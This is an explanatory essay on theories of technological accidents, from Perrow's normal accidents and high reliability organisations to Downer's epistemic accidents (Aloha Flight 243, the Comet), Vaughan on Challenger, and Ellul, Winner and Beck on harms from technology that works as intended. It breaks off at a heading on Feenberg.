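The usual remedy for an unreliable part is to add a backup, but Perrow thought this often helped less than engineers expected. Suppose a plant has two safeguards, and each fails once in every 1,000 emergencies. In a million emergencies, the main safeguard fails 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, the backup also fails in about one of those cases.

Now suppose that 5% of failures have a cause that disables both safeguards, such as extreme cold or a mistake by the crew that maintains them. The chance that both fail is then 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)², or about 0.000051. This is about fifty times what it would be if the safeguards failed independently.

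| Safeguards | Total failures per million emergencies |
|---|---|
| One | 1,000 |
| Two, independent | 1 |
| Two, with 5% of failures shared | About 51 |
| Three, independent | 0.001 |
| Three, with 5% of failures shared by all | About 50 |

Even with shared failures, the first backup reduces total failures from 1,000 to 51. The second prevents only about one more, so engineers would do more good by spending the money for it on removing the shared causes.

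The closed valves at Three Mile Island may be an example. The emergency feedwater system had two lines, but workers closed the valves on both during a routine test two days before the accident and may have forgotten to reopen them.

Backups can also encourage people to take risks. If managers start running the plant in conditions where each safeguard fails once in 50 emergencies, both will fail in about 1.4 of every 1,000 emergencies, even if the portion of failures with a shared cause stays at 5%. One safeguard in the original conditions would have been safer. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues describe something like this before the Challenger disaster in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). The joints in the shuttle's booster rockets had a second rubber ring in case the first leaked. NASA's managers trusted it enough to launch in cold weather, but the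 failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second.

Sometimes a safeguard itself causes an accident. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that the designers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that redundancy may do more harm than good, partly because people may check less carefully when they know someone else is also checking. The calculation shows that nobody can judge a backup from its own failure rate alone, though it doesn't show that redundancy generally does more harm than good.

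### The disasters that Perrow excluded

Perrow did not think the great industrial disasters of the 1980s were really system accidents, the kind his theory in *Normal Accidents* explains. In his view, Challenger, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, the explosion at Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were all clearly avoidable, and designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes. He says component failure accidents are vastly more common than system accidents.

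Perrow gives three reasons why preventable accidents still happen. Companies under pressure to produce run their equipment harder and hire cheaper, less experienced workers. Investigators often have an interest in blaming an operator, because replacing an operator costs less than redesigning the system. The public also bears much of the harm. Perrow mentions a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by inspecting property, so it hired more traders and cut inspectors. Its trading profits covered the losses from extra fires and explosions, but other people suffered the damage.

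Perrow also used Bhopal to explain why accidents seldom become catastrophes. Hundreds of chemical plants could have released as much poison, and the American government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same potential. But a catastrophe also requires the wrong wind, a nearby population, no warning and a poor emergency response. The Flixborough chemical plant in England exploded on a Saturday in 1974, when few people were at work. If Perrow is right, a long period without a catastrophe may reflect luck more than the condition of the plants.

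### Organisations that seldom fail

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high reliability organisations. The staff know the technology well, treat small errors as warnings, and put safety first. Researchers in this tradition concluded that a well-run organisation can avoid system accidents.

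They also found evidence against Perrow's view that an organisation cannot be both centralised and decentralised. An aircraft carrier has a strict chain of command, but according to La Porte and Consolini (1991) even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. During a crisis, decisions pass to whoever has the relevant expertise, whatever their rank.

Leveson and colleagues think this example is less impressive than it looks. The sailor can decide only in favour of safety, and a carrier usually has little other traffic around it. At a busy airport, a pilot who calls off a landing may fly towards an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and this has led to near misses. Neither the pilot nor any single controller has enough information to prevent them, so someone has to change the procedures or the runways. Letting people on the spot decide works best where the designers have already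 made sure that their choices are safe.

They also question whether other organisations can copy these methods. La Porte and Consolini described organisations that almost fully understood a slowly changing technology, and they observed carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather with little harm. A drug company or a space agency does not have these advantages. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline, although its managers said safety came first. Because the researchers picked organisations with good records, they could not tell whether organisations with bad records followed the same practices.

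A good record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Roberts suggested calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. But an organisation with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe on each of 20,000 occasions would still have a better than one in eight chance of a perfect record. A 1 in 10,000 risk may be acceptable for each landing on an aircraft carrier, but not for each alarm that could start a nuclear war.

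### Sagan's comparison

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested normal accident theory and high reliability theory by examining accidents and near misses in the control of American nuclear weapons. The weapons' safety record seemed to support high reliability theory because there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion.

One night in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm. The intruder was probably a bear. The alarm was connected to other bases in the region, but faulty wiring at Volk Field in Wisconsin instead set off the signal for pilots to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer stopped them on the runway.

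Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained his cases better, and he added two points to it. People in a complex organisation can attend to only a few things at once, and its departments protect their own interests. As a result, training was often poor and staff often learned nothing from accidents. Perrow welcomed both additions.

Leveson and colleagues point out that one could read Sagan's near misses as evidence of either luck or strong defences. At Volk Field, a fence alarm and a takeoff signal interacted in the way Perrow would expect, while the officer who stopped the aircraft behaved as high reliability researchers would hope. The near misses show that a perfect record can conceal considerable danger, but to judge how much, we would also need to know how often such false alarms occurred and how many further safeguards remained.

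### How many accidents fit, and how to measure them

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that Perrow's theory applies to only a very small category of accidents. Perrow's list of exclusions supports this objection. A theory that covers few accidents can still be important if those accidents are serious enough, but the four famous disasters Perrow excluded did far more damage than Three Mile Island.

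Hopkins also thinks that recent attempts to expand the theory by adding group interests and power end up replacing it. This seems right about part of Sagan's argument. Departments that hide their mistakes to protect themselves can do so in a loosely coupled organisation too, so complexity is no longer the main explanation.

Another objection is that Perrow's concepts are too vague to show which systems the theory covers. He gives long lists of features but no scale for either dimension, and he admitted in a footnote that he may have rated some systems partly by their accidents. If a researcher calls a system linear because it has few accidents, that system can't then count as evidence that linear systems have few accidents.

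Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow's ratings also fail to match the accident record. He rates aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, but commercial flying has a very low accident rate. He rates mining much lower, though it has historically been very dangerous. This comparison is not entirely fair to Perrow, because he predicted more system accidents, not more accidents of every kind, and simple roof falls can kill many people in a mine. However, this distinction makes the theory harder to test, since researchers must first agree on which accidents count as system accidents.

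Their more damaging criticism is that Perrow rates whole industries, although two plants in the same industry may have quite different designs. The same mistake weakens the case for high reliability. Air traffic control is loosely coupled, because controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so its good record cannot show that organisations can master tight coupling.

Complexity and coupling can be measured better. Perrow cites work by Wolf and Berniker (1999), who measured both in the petroleum industry, and says their results support and extend his theory. Perrow is not a neutral judge of his own theory, but their study is the right sort of test because it compares plants within one industry that have similar hazards.

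According to its publisher, the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* treated the millennium bug as the "quintessential 'Normal Accident'" of the time. Two years later, Perrow wrote that repairs had prevented a worldwide accident, but also that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. Some cash machines and power plants failed without setting off further failures. He concluded that his theory suits single systems, such as a plant or an aircraft, which may be only loosely coupled to one another. This is a reason to doubt that every large network is heading toward Virilio's integral accident.

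### Leveson on accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both schools confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while poisoning the neighbours, and a plant that never operates is safe but produces nothing.

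NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 because its designers had overlooked an interaction between the legs and the software. When the legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced brief false signals, which was normal and expected. As specified, the software treated these signals as a sign that the spacecraft had landed, and it shut down the engines while the lander was still above the surface. Leveson and colleagues say that every component met its requirements.

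The loss does not quite fit Perrow's definition of a system accident, which requires several failures to interact. He could count the designers' mistake as one failure, but there were no others for it to interact with. A spare set of identical legs and software would not have helped, because it would have done the same thing.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Her method, STAMP, begins with rules that a system must never break. For example, the power must be off whenever the door to a high-voltage cabinet is open. Investigators then ask who or what should have enforced each rule, what information they had, and what they believed about the system at the time. Control here includes regulations, training and shared habits as well as switches and managers' orders.

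At Three Mile Island, the relevant rule was that water must always cover the core. The operators were supposed to enforce it, but they had no direct measurement of the water in the reactor, and the light on their panel showed whether the valve had power, not whether it was open. They believed the system was full, and their actions made sense given that belief. The regulator and the suppliers were also supposed to help enforce the rule, and they should have passed the Babcock & Wilcox engineer's warning on to the operators. Leveson's approach therefore covers both the misleading instruments that interested Perrow and the management failures that Hopkins emphasises.

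It can also deal with accidents in which every decision looks reasonable by itself. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. According to the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, whose analysis Leveson and colleagues use, different people had decided on the ship's design, the harbour, the loading of cargo and passengers, and the timetable, and none of them knew how their choices would combine.

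Leveson is more hopeful than Perrow because she does not accept that safety measures must make a system more complex. Engineers can replace a dangerous chemical with a harmless one, or make two plugs in different shapes so that nobody can connect the wrong wires. Such changes remove a hazard and may also simplify the system. This is a good answer to Perrow's argument about backups, though such changes do not help much when a machine is built to produce the hazard, as a reactor is built to produce heat.

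Leveson's approach may explain accidents too easily. After any accident, an investigator can find some rule that nobody enforced well enough, so a list of such findings does not confirm the theory. The theory is more useful when engineers apply it in advance. When Leveson's group modelled NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, they found that hurrying development would shorten the schedule by less than 2%, because more work would have to be redone, and would make the design much less safe. Managers can use a prediction this specific, but the simulation's assumptions could be wrong, and engineers cannot write rules against dangers they do not know about.

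## Accidents caused by mistaken engineering knowledge

Engineers can only guard against failures they believe are possible. If they are wrong about a material, they may follow every rule and still build something that breaks. John Downer, who studies technology at the University of Bristol, called this an epistemic accident in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), meaning one that happens because a well-founded engineering belief was false. He developed the idea in an article, *737-Cabriolet* (2011), and a book, *Rational Accidents* (2024), whose title is his later name for such failures. They differ from what Merton called error because the people involved have not misjudged the available facts, which support their belief.

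### Why passing a test is not proof

Jet engines have to survive sucking in birds, so testers run an engine at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) reports that testers use freshly killed birds because thawed ones lose moisture, but that experts still dispute which species to use, how many, and at what speed. Each choice depends on a belief about which features of a real collision matter. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance. Engineers can test those beliefs, but each new test requires further choices, and no finite number of tests can check them all.

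The makers of the Comet, the first jet airliner, put a section of its cabin through about 18,000 cycles of pressure to test for metal fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads. In early 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after only about 1,290 and 900 flights. The makers had earlier tested the same section's strength at a much higher pressure. That test had stretched the metal where the stress was greatest and made it last longer, so the fatigue test was not a reliable guide to how long the cabins of Comets in service would last.

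Downer takes the general argument from philosophers and historians of science such as David Bloor and Thomas Kuhn, who held that no experiment settles a fact beyond all doubt. He concludes that before a machine fails, engineers may have no way to tell which of their beliefs are false, so even a well-made and well-run machine can fail.

The historian Edward Constant replied that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer agrees, but he thinks small doubts matter when a machine must almost never fail. American regulators expect each safety-critical system on an airliner to run for an average of more than a billion hours between failures. One system would take over 114,000 years to run that long. Even a billion hours without a failure would not prove that a system meets this standard, because one that failed every half a billion hours on average would have about a 14% chance of lasting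 that long. To be 95% confident that the average is at least a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead test the parts and calculate the effect of backups, but if they wrongly assume that the backups fail independently, the result can be wrong by a large factor.

The argument shows that any engineering belief could be false, but it does not show that a false belief will cause a crash. Virilio's argument about the shipwreck has a similar gap. Downer says that epistemic accidents must exist if erroneous beliefs cause some accidents and even the best knowledge is uncertain. His conclusion also requires that some of the beliefs that cause accidents were well supported, which is easy to accept after the Comet crashes. The argument does not establish how many accidents are of this kind, and Downer does not claim that there are many.

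### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 on a short flight between Hawaiian islands had just reached 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of the upper fuselage tore away. *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists 89 passengers and six crew on board. The rush of air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the aircraft. Eight other people were seriously injured, but the pilots landed safely on Maui.

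Engineers thought this could not happen because they believed that fatigue cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them in time, and that any split in the skin would do limited damage. Metal strips called tear straps divided the skin into panels about ten inches square. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn, opening a flap of skin that would let the air out without weakening the rest of the fuselage. The design allowed for a crack of up to 40 inches.

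Boeing's engineers expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade, so they tested a pressurised fuselage by driving two 15-inch blades into it. The skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights they had planned for, and found no major cracks. The Aloha aircraft had made 89,680 flights before its accident, more than planned but far fewer than the test had simulated.

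But the test fuselage was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory, while the Aloha aircraft had spent 19 years in service and flew in warm, salty air. On early 737s, an adhesive was supposed to carry the load where one sheet of skin overlapped the next. Workers had to keep the adhesive very cold until they used it, because it stuck badly if it gathered moisture or warmed too early. Salt water could then enter the joint and corrode the metal, which pushed the sheets apart and left the rivets to carry the load. The rivet holes had sharp edges that concentrated the stress, and tiny cracks formed at many neighbouring holes. On Flight 243, the cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop.

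The belief in safe flapping also affected inspections. According to *Boeing 737-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, engineers had drawn up special inspections for older airliners a few years earlier. They left out the thin fuselage skin because they expected any serious damage to it to be obvious. The inspections therefore lacked a check that might have shown this belief was false.

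Regulators later required airlines to control corrosion and replace parts of the joints. Manufacturers had to show through full-scale tests that new designs would not develop widespread cracking within an aircraft's planned life. In 2010 Downer wrote that there had never been another incident like it. In April 2011, a joint on a Southwest Airlines 737 split open along about five feet because of a manufacturing fault, but the aircraft landed and no one died.

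### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Flight 243 is less clearly an epistemic accident than Downer suggests, because people had known about trouble in the joints for 18 years.

| Year | What people had found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Corrosion in the joints | Boeing told airlines how to seal them, which only partly worked |
| 1972 | Continuing trouble with the adhesive | Boeing changed the joint on new aircraft and told airlines to inspect old ones for corrosion |
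| 1974 | Tear straps coming unstuck | Boeing added checks for fatigue cracks in the joints, though nobody had yet found any in service |
| 1987 | Fatigue cracks in four joints | Boeing advised checks of all the lengthwise joints, but the FAA ordered checks of only two |

The joint that failed was not one of those two. An FAA employee testified that the agency had considered which joints were most likely to crack and how much work the inspections would involve.

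Aloha had also scheduled its major inspections by flight hours, although cracks grow mainly with the number of flights, and its flights averaged only about 24 minutes. It split each major inspection into 52 packages, and mechanics did some of these overnight on aircraft that had to fly the next morning. After the accident, investigators found bulging skin and popped rivets on almost every 737 the airline owned. They concluded that the probable cause was the maintenance programme's failure to detect the damage. A passenger had seen a crack near the door as she boarded but did not tell the crew.

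Downer replies that such signs look clear only in retrospect, and that experts could see them without knowing what they meant. This is a fair defence of a mechanic who saw a popped rivet, but a weaker one of the airline and the FAA, because people can follow advice to inspect a joint without understanding how cracks join up. If Aloha had properly checked every joint that Boeing listed, it would probably have found the cracks while still believing that the tear straps would work. Aloha missed the cracks because of poor maintenance, and the false belief about the straps led engineers to expect that the aircraft would survive a missed crack.

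Downer also says that he uses the case as an illustration and that his concept does not depend on it. That is true, but the Comet would have been a better illustration.

### How epistemic accidents differ from system accidents

Downer compares epistemic accidents with Perrow's system accidents, which come from several small failures interacting. He regards both as unavoidable, but for different reasons.

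| Question | System accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Does it need a complex system? | Yes, and a tightly coupled one | No, a single panel can fail |
| Does innovation raise the risk? | Not by itself | Yes |
| Is the same accident likely to happen again? | No | Yes, until someone finds the false belief |
| Does it teach engineers much? | No | Yes |

An epistemic accident is likely to recur because every machine of the same design depends on the same mistake. Downer argues that if Flight 243 had vanished into the Pacific, other old 737s would have failed in the same way. A system accident, by contrast, requires a coincidence that may never happen again. Downer thinks that engineers learned nothing new about valves from the one that stuck at Three Mile Island, but that the torn fuselage of Flight 243 changed what they believed about cracks.

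He overstates the contrast. Most of the failures at Three Mile Island had happened before, and so had the operators' mistake. Afterwards the nuclear industry changed its control rooms and operator training. It did learn from the accident, though the lessons were about people and instruments rather than valves.

Experience with a young fleet of aircraft may not be a reliable guide to an old one, even if the design stays the same. Downer reasons that a panel made from a new material is riskier than an aluminium one, because engineers have decades of experience with aluminium. But the skin of Flight 243 was aluminium, and the aircraft was unusual in its age and the number of short flights it had made.

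### How aviation became safe

Airliners have proved as safe as their makers predicted, which is odd if tests cannot establish that a system will run for a billion hours. Downer cites an estimate that someone who took a random airline flight every day for 19,000 years would have an even chance of dying in a crash. He explains the accurate predictions by arguing that regulators really rely on how earlier aircraft performed, not on the tests. They check that the changes in a new model are small and assume that it will be about as safe.

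Learning from accidents only works if designs change slowly, so airliner makers waited until air forces had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before adopting them. It also requires investigators who find out why each aircraft failed, and a great deal of flying, because rare faults take a long time to appear. In 1980 the head of the FAA told Congress that understanding aircraft takes fifty to seventy years. Many passengers died during those years in accidents that helped make flying safer for later passengers.

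Downer uses Concorde, which had an unusual wing and flew at over twice the speed of other airliners, as evidence that the method does not transfer to a new design. Concorde had only one fatal crash in 27 years of service, but just 14 of the planes carried passengers, and they made about 50,000 flights, compared with about 232 million by Boeing 737s in the same period. One crash is too few to estimate a rate precisely. Still, if the risk had been as low as one in a million per flight, the chance of any crash in 50,000 flights would have been only about 5%, so Downer is probably right that Concorde was more dangerous.

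The Concorde crash does not show that engineers lacked knowledge. A strip of metal on the runway burst a tyre, and the debris led to a ruptured fuel tank and a fire. French investigators counted 57 earlier tyre failures, six of which had led to holes in the tanks.

Conservative design also depends on honest judgment about whether a change is small. In 2018 and 2019, two 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after new software, acting on false readings from a single sensor, repeatedly pushed their noses down. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer attributes these crashes to avoidable design shortcomings. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX, apparently because somebody had left out the bolts. Downer regards this as an avoidable manufacturing or maintenance error. He adds that regulators can never perfectly define a "light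 modification". A company can therefore present a risky new part as a minor change to an aircraft with a good record.

### Where one failure is too many

In 2011 there were about 400 commercial reactors in the world. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the 1950s, they would have accumulated only about 200 million hours of operation. Their designs also vary much more than those of airliners, so engineers may learn little about one design from experience with another. Nuclear regulators therefore have to predict safety from tests and calculations, which aviation regulators only appear to do. Downer cites an estimate that serious meltdowns have occurred about once in every 3,000 years of reactor operation. With 400 reactors, that rate would mean one every seven or eight years.

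Aviation engineers could learn from crashes because each one killed a limited number of people and the rest of the industry could continue. Few societies would accept dozens of meltdowns in order to develop a better reactor. With some technologies, even one failure might be too many. Downer discusses an engineered microbe that, according to one scientist's research, might have endangered plant life if it had spread. Nobody could responsibly have released it to test her finding.

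Downer accepts that the nuclear industry learns something from minor faults and near misses, but he thinks these lessons are fewer and less useful than those of aviation. Building many small reactors to the same design might help by providing relevant experience faster. But if the design depended on a false belief, all the reactors would have the same fault.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

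Downer describes accidents that come without any recognisable warning, but the American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied one that followed years of warnings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she asked why NASA kept flying the space shuttle when the joints in its booster rockets were visibly not working as designed.

Rubber rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to reach them. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one ring. Engineers cut rings to imitate the damage and found that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal, so they accepted the risk. On a flight in April 1985, gas burned past the first ring in one joint and damaged the second. NASA then imposed a formal restriction on launches, but its managers waived it before every later flight.

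Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for a process in which people notice something that breaks their own standard, study it, and find a reason to tolerate it. The next successful flight seems to confirm that they were right, and they judge the next anomaly by the new standard. On her account, NASA's managers mostly followed the agency's rules, so each step looked like ordinary engineering. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule.

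Richard Feynman objected that NASA had no safety margin to measure in the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had meant the O-rings that sealed the joints not to burn at all, so any burning showed that they did not understand how the joints worked.

On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against flying below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers challenged their evidence, Thiokol's managers overruled them, and Challenger lifted off at 36°F. When the engineers compared damage with temperature, they had looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster also included the flights without damage. O-rings had been damaged on 4 of the 21 launches at 61°F or above,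 and on all three launches below that. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the three coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage was under 2%. Choosing the dividing line after seeing the data can make a pattern look stronger than it is, but anyone at NASA or Thiokol could have made the comparison before the launch.

Vaughan and Downer agree that sensible people using accepted methods can cause a disaster. But Challenger was not an epistemic accident, because there was already documented evidence that the joint was unsafe, and the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned his managers in July 1985 that the joint might cause deaths. At Aloha, staff came to regard corrosion as normal, which fits Vaughan's account better than Downer's.

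Vaughan's term "normalisation of deviance" is easy to misapply in hindsight. Engineers often have good reason to relax a standard after learning more, but an observer who already knows that a rocket exploded may use the term for any such change. A fairer test is whether the engineers could explain an anomaly well enough to predict the next one. NASA's engineers could not, since the damage in April 1985 was far worse than the earlier tests had led them to expect.

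### Telling an unavoidable mistake from a culpable one

Downer recognises that companies might call an accident epistemic to escape blame, and he offers no simple rule for deciding when they are right. Four questions would at least narrow the matter:

- Had anyone tested the belief in conditions like those in which the machine failed?
- Had evidence against it reached somebody who could act?
- Would another check have been cheap compared with the possible harm?
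- Did people keep looking for signs that they were wrong?

The 737's designers do fairly well on these questions. They tested their beliefs seriously, and they could not have exposed a fuselage to salty air for 19 years before selling the aircraft. The FAA does less well, because by 1987 it had reports of cracks in joints that its order did not cover.

Downer counts the cargo door failures of the DC-10 airliner as epistemic accidents, but the warnings that came before the fatal crash weaken the case for this. A door blew out in a ground test in 1970, and another in flight over Ontario in June 1972. Later that month Dan Applegate, an engineer at a company that helped build the aircraft, wrote that he expected more doors to open and aircraft to be lost. In March 1974 a door opened on a flight from Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

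The same false belief can cause more than one accident, and the people responsible may have a good excuse for the first but not for the second. When the airline resumed Comet flights in March 1954, nobody knew why one of the planes had broken up earlier that year, and another broke up about two weeks later.

Hindsight makes all these judgements harder. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told some people how a historical event had turned out and asked them how likely each possible outcome had been. They rated the reported outcome as more likely than people who had not been told did. An accident investigator also knows the outcome, and therefore knows which of thousands of reports to look for.

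Documents written before the accident offer some protection against hindsight, which cannot have influenced what Applegate wrote but can still influence which documents investigators choose. If an airline's engineers send 500 equally alarming memos a year and almost none are followed by an accident, a manager who overlooked the important one may not have been careless. Carelessness is a more likely explanation if they sent only two. Investigators could test for the influence of hindsight by giving independent engineers the maintenance records of ten similar fleets, without saying which one had the accident, and asking which aircraft they would ground.

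## Harm from technology that works as intended

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) thought that technology did its worst harm when it worked as intended. If every car in a country ran perfectly, people would still breathe the exhaust, and towns would still have to make room for the traffic. Investigators can usually say what failed after a cargo door opens in flight or a relief valve sticks, but in cases like Ellul's nothing has failed. Most harms of this kind, such as traffic jams, are unintended consequences but not accidents. Ellul and several later writers blamed technology as a whole for them, and two recent papers make a similar argument about artificial intelligence.

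### Ellul on the ambivalence of technical progress

Ellul wrote about what he called *technique*, meaning any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, so it includes bookkeeping and advertising as well as machines. In *The Technological Bluff* (1988) he argued that technical progress is ambivalent, by which he meant that its good and bad effects arrive together, however well people use it. He put this in four theses:

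- All technical progress has a price.
- At each stage it raises more and greater problems than it solves.
- Its harmful effects cannot be separated from its good ones.
- It has a great number of unforeseeable effects.

A technology that works as intended can still cause losses, and not only financial ones. A mill that makes cheap cloth may end a village's weaving trade, and there is no common unit for comparing the lost craft with the savings on a shirt. It is hard to deny that technologies cause such losses, but this proves little, because refusing a technology causes losses too.

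The second thesis is bolder, and false as a general rule. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and vaccination had eradicated it by 1980. A follower of Ellul could reply that saving so many children helped to cause rapid population growth. But that growth has slowed since the 1960s, partly because of contraception, which is another technique, and few parents would consider population growth a greater problem than children dying of smallpox.

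Ellul's third thesis, that a technology's harms are inseparable from its benefits, is true of some harms but not others. Oil companies took the lead out of petrol and found other ways to stop engines knocking, and a catalytic converter removes most of the carbon monoxide from the exhaust. But burning petrol always produces carbon dioxide, about 2.3 kilograms per litre, because the same reaction releases the energy. The thesis therefore holds for carbon dioxide but not for lead, and anyone who calls a harm inseparable from a benefit should be able to explain what connects them.

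In the fourth thesis, Ellul distinguished the effects people want from those they can foresee and those they cannot. If a technology always has some effects that no one can foresee, a government cannot decide whether to adopt it by adding up its costs and benefits. The government may still know enough to reject the worst options, and some of the unforeseeable effects may be welcome.

### Winner on drift and reverse adaptation

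In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner described "technological drift", through which a society could lose its direction without any machine running out of control. People adopt one technique after another, each for a sensible reason, and adjust to the side effects as they come, but nobody considers where all the changes are leading.

Winner (1986) later blamed this harm partly on how people think about tools. In *The Whale and the Reactor*, he says most people leave making things to engineers and think using them is too simple to need much thought, as when they pick up a telephone, talk and put it down. This view overlooks how technology can change the activity it serves, as a robot in a factory changes what counts as work there. In the early days of shared computers, a student told Winner that his essay would be late because it had crashed. Winner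 assumed that the argument had collapsed. Once he understood that the student meant the computer, the two of them had to work out whether this was a good excuse.

Winner also described reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. An organisation with a large and expensive system may look for a mission that suits the system, encourage people to want what it supplies, or influence the officials who regulate it. Suppose a school buys a machine that marks multiple-choice tests, and the machine works perfectly. If the teachers gradually come to value whatever such tests can measure, the school's results may improve while its pupils write worse essays, and the teachers who might have noticed the decline will no longer be looking for it.

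Not every change of this kind is a loss. Many people learned to read for business or religion and then discovered they liked novels. To show that a change of aims is harmful, a critic has to give some reason to think people would reject the change if they could compare their new aims with their old ones.

### Beck on a society occupied with its side effects

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck published *Risk Society* in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster. He argued that industrial societies had once quarrelled mainly over how to distribute goods such as wages and housing, but as they grew richer they quarrelled more over how to distribute hazards. Industry produced pollution, and a growing number of scientists, officials, lawyers and companies made a living from measuring it, regulating it or cleaning it up. Beck called this stage reflexive modernisation, because society now had to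 deal with the results of its own modernisation.

Many of the new hazards are invisible. After Chernobyl, rain carried radioactive caesium onto hills in Wales, and the British government restricted the sale of sheep from some farms there until 2012. Farmers could not see or taste the caesium, so they depended on experts to tell them whether their lambs were safe, and on officials to decide how much radiation counted as safe.

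Beck also wrote that "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic", meaning that money offers less protection from modern hazards than from hunger. He admitted that the poor still suffer more from many of these hazards, and the slogan is misleading even about smog, since richer people can move away from main roads. Beck expected such hazards to occupy politicians, but that does not necessarily mean life has become more dangerous. After London's smog of December 1952 killed thousands of people, Parliament passed a Clean Air Act in 1956, which reduced the smog. A society may also worry more about side effects because fewer of its people die from other causes.

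### How a town comes to depend on the car

Drift is easier to judge with a numerical example. Suppose 10,000 people travel into a town each morning. If they all go by bus, the journey takes 30 minutes. A car is always ten minutes faster than the bus, but every thousand cars on the road add three minutes to everyone's journey, whether by car or bus.

| People driving | Minutes by car | Minutes by bus | Average journey |
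|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 (for the first to try it) | 30 | 30 |
| 5,000 | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 60 (for anyone who goes back) | 50 |

Suppose 10,000 people in a town travel by bus, and each journey takes 30 minutes. Each person who switches to a car saves ten minutes, but the extra car adds 0.003 minutes to each of the 10,000 journeys, or 30 minutes in total, so the town as a whole loses 20 minutes. When everyone has switched, each journey takes 50 minutes, and anyone who returns to the bus will need an hour.

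Better foresight would not help these travellers. Even someone who had seen the whole table on the first day would save time by driving, because one person staying on the bus barely affects the traffic. They would all have to act together to get back to 30 minutes.

The result depends on the numbers. If each thousand cars added only half a minute, the journey would take 25 minutes once everyone drove, and everyone would be better off than before. The model also leaves out other benefits of cars, such as carrying shopping or getting home at midnight. Whether sensible choices add up to a bad outcome therefore depends on the particular town, and we cannot work it out from a general theory of technology.

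Over the years the bus company cuts services as it loses passengers, until even people who dislike driving need a car. Streets become less sociable too. Winner imagines a driver who sees his neighbour out walking and tries to invite him to dinner by sounding his horn and shouting across the road, but the car behind starts honking and he has to drive on.

Technology that works as intended can also lead to reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their goals to fit the means they have. American traffic engineers grade roads from A to F by how long drivers are delayed. For decades, California's environmental reviews could count such a delay as environmental damage, so a bus lane might fail the review for slowing cars. Since 2020 the state has generally looked instead at how much extra driving a project will cause.

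### Whether the view is determinist

Critics often dismiss arguments like Ellul's as technological determinism. Swer (2014), in *Determining technology*, shows that the label covers two ideas. The strict one is that the laws of nature and the present state of technology allow only one future for society. Hardly anyone has ever believed this. The looser one is that technology is an important force that shapes and limits social change. An argument against the strict version does not refute the looser one.

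Scholars disagree about who the determinists are. The historian Merritt Roe Smith, whom Swer cites, names Winner, Ellul and Lewis Mumford as three key determinist thinkers. But van de Poel's *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* places Winner mainly among those who regard technology as a human product, because he thought technology appears to have a will of its own only when people misunderstand it. The determinist label fits Ellul better, since he described technique as developing largely independently of human choices.

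The town suggests that the looser version of determinism is partly true. Everyone there is free to take the bus, yet anyone who knows the journey times can predict the traffic jam. The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2015) similarly argues that military and economic competition limits what societies can do in the long run, even if each can ignore it for a while. This gives determinism a mechanism, and suggests that the mechanism should fail when competitors can agree on a different outcome and enforce the agreement, as governments did with CFCs.

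### Feenberg on remaking technology

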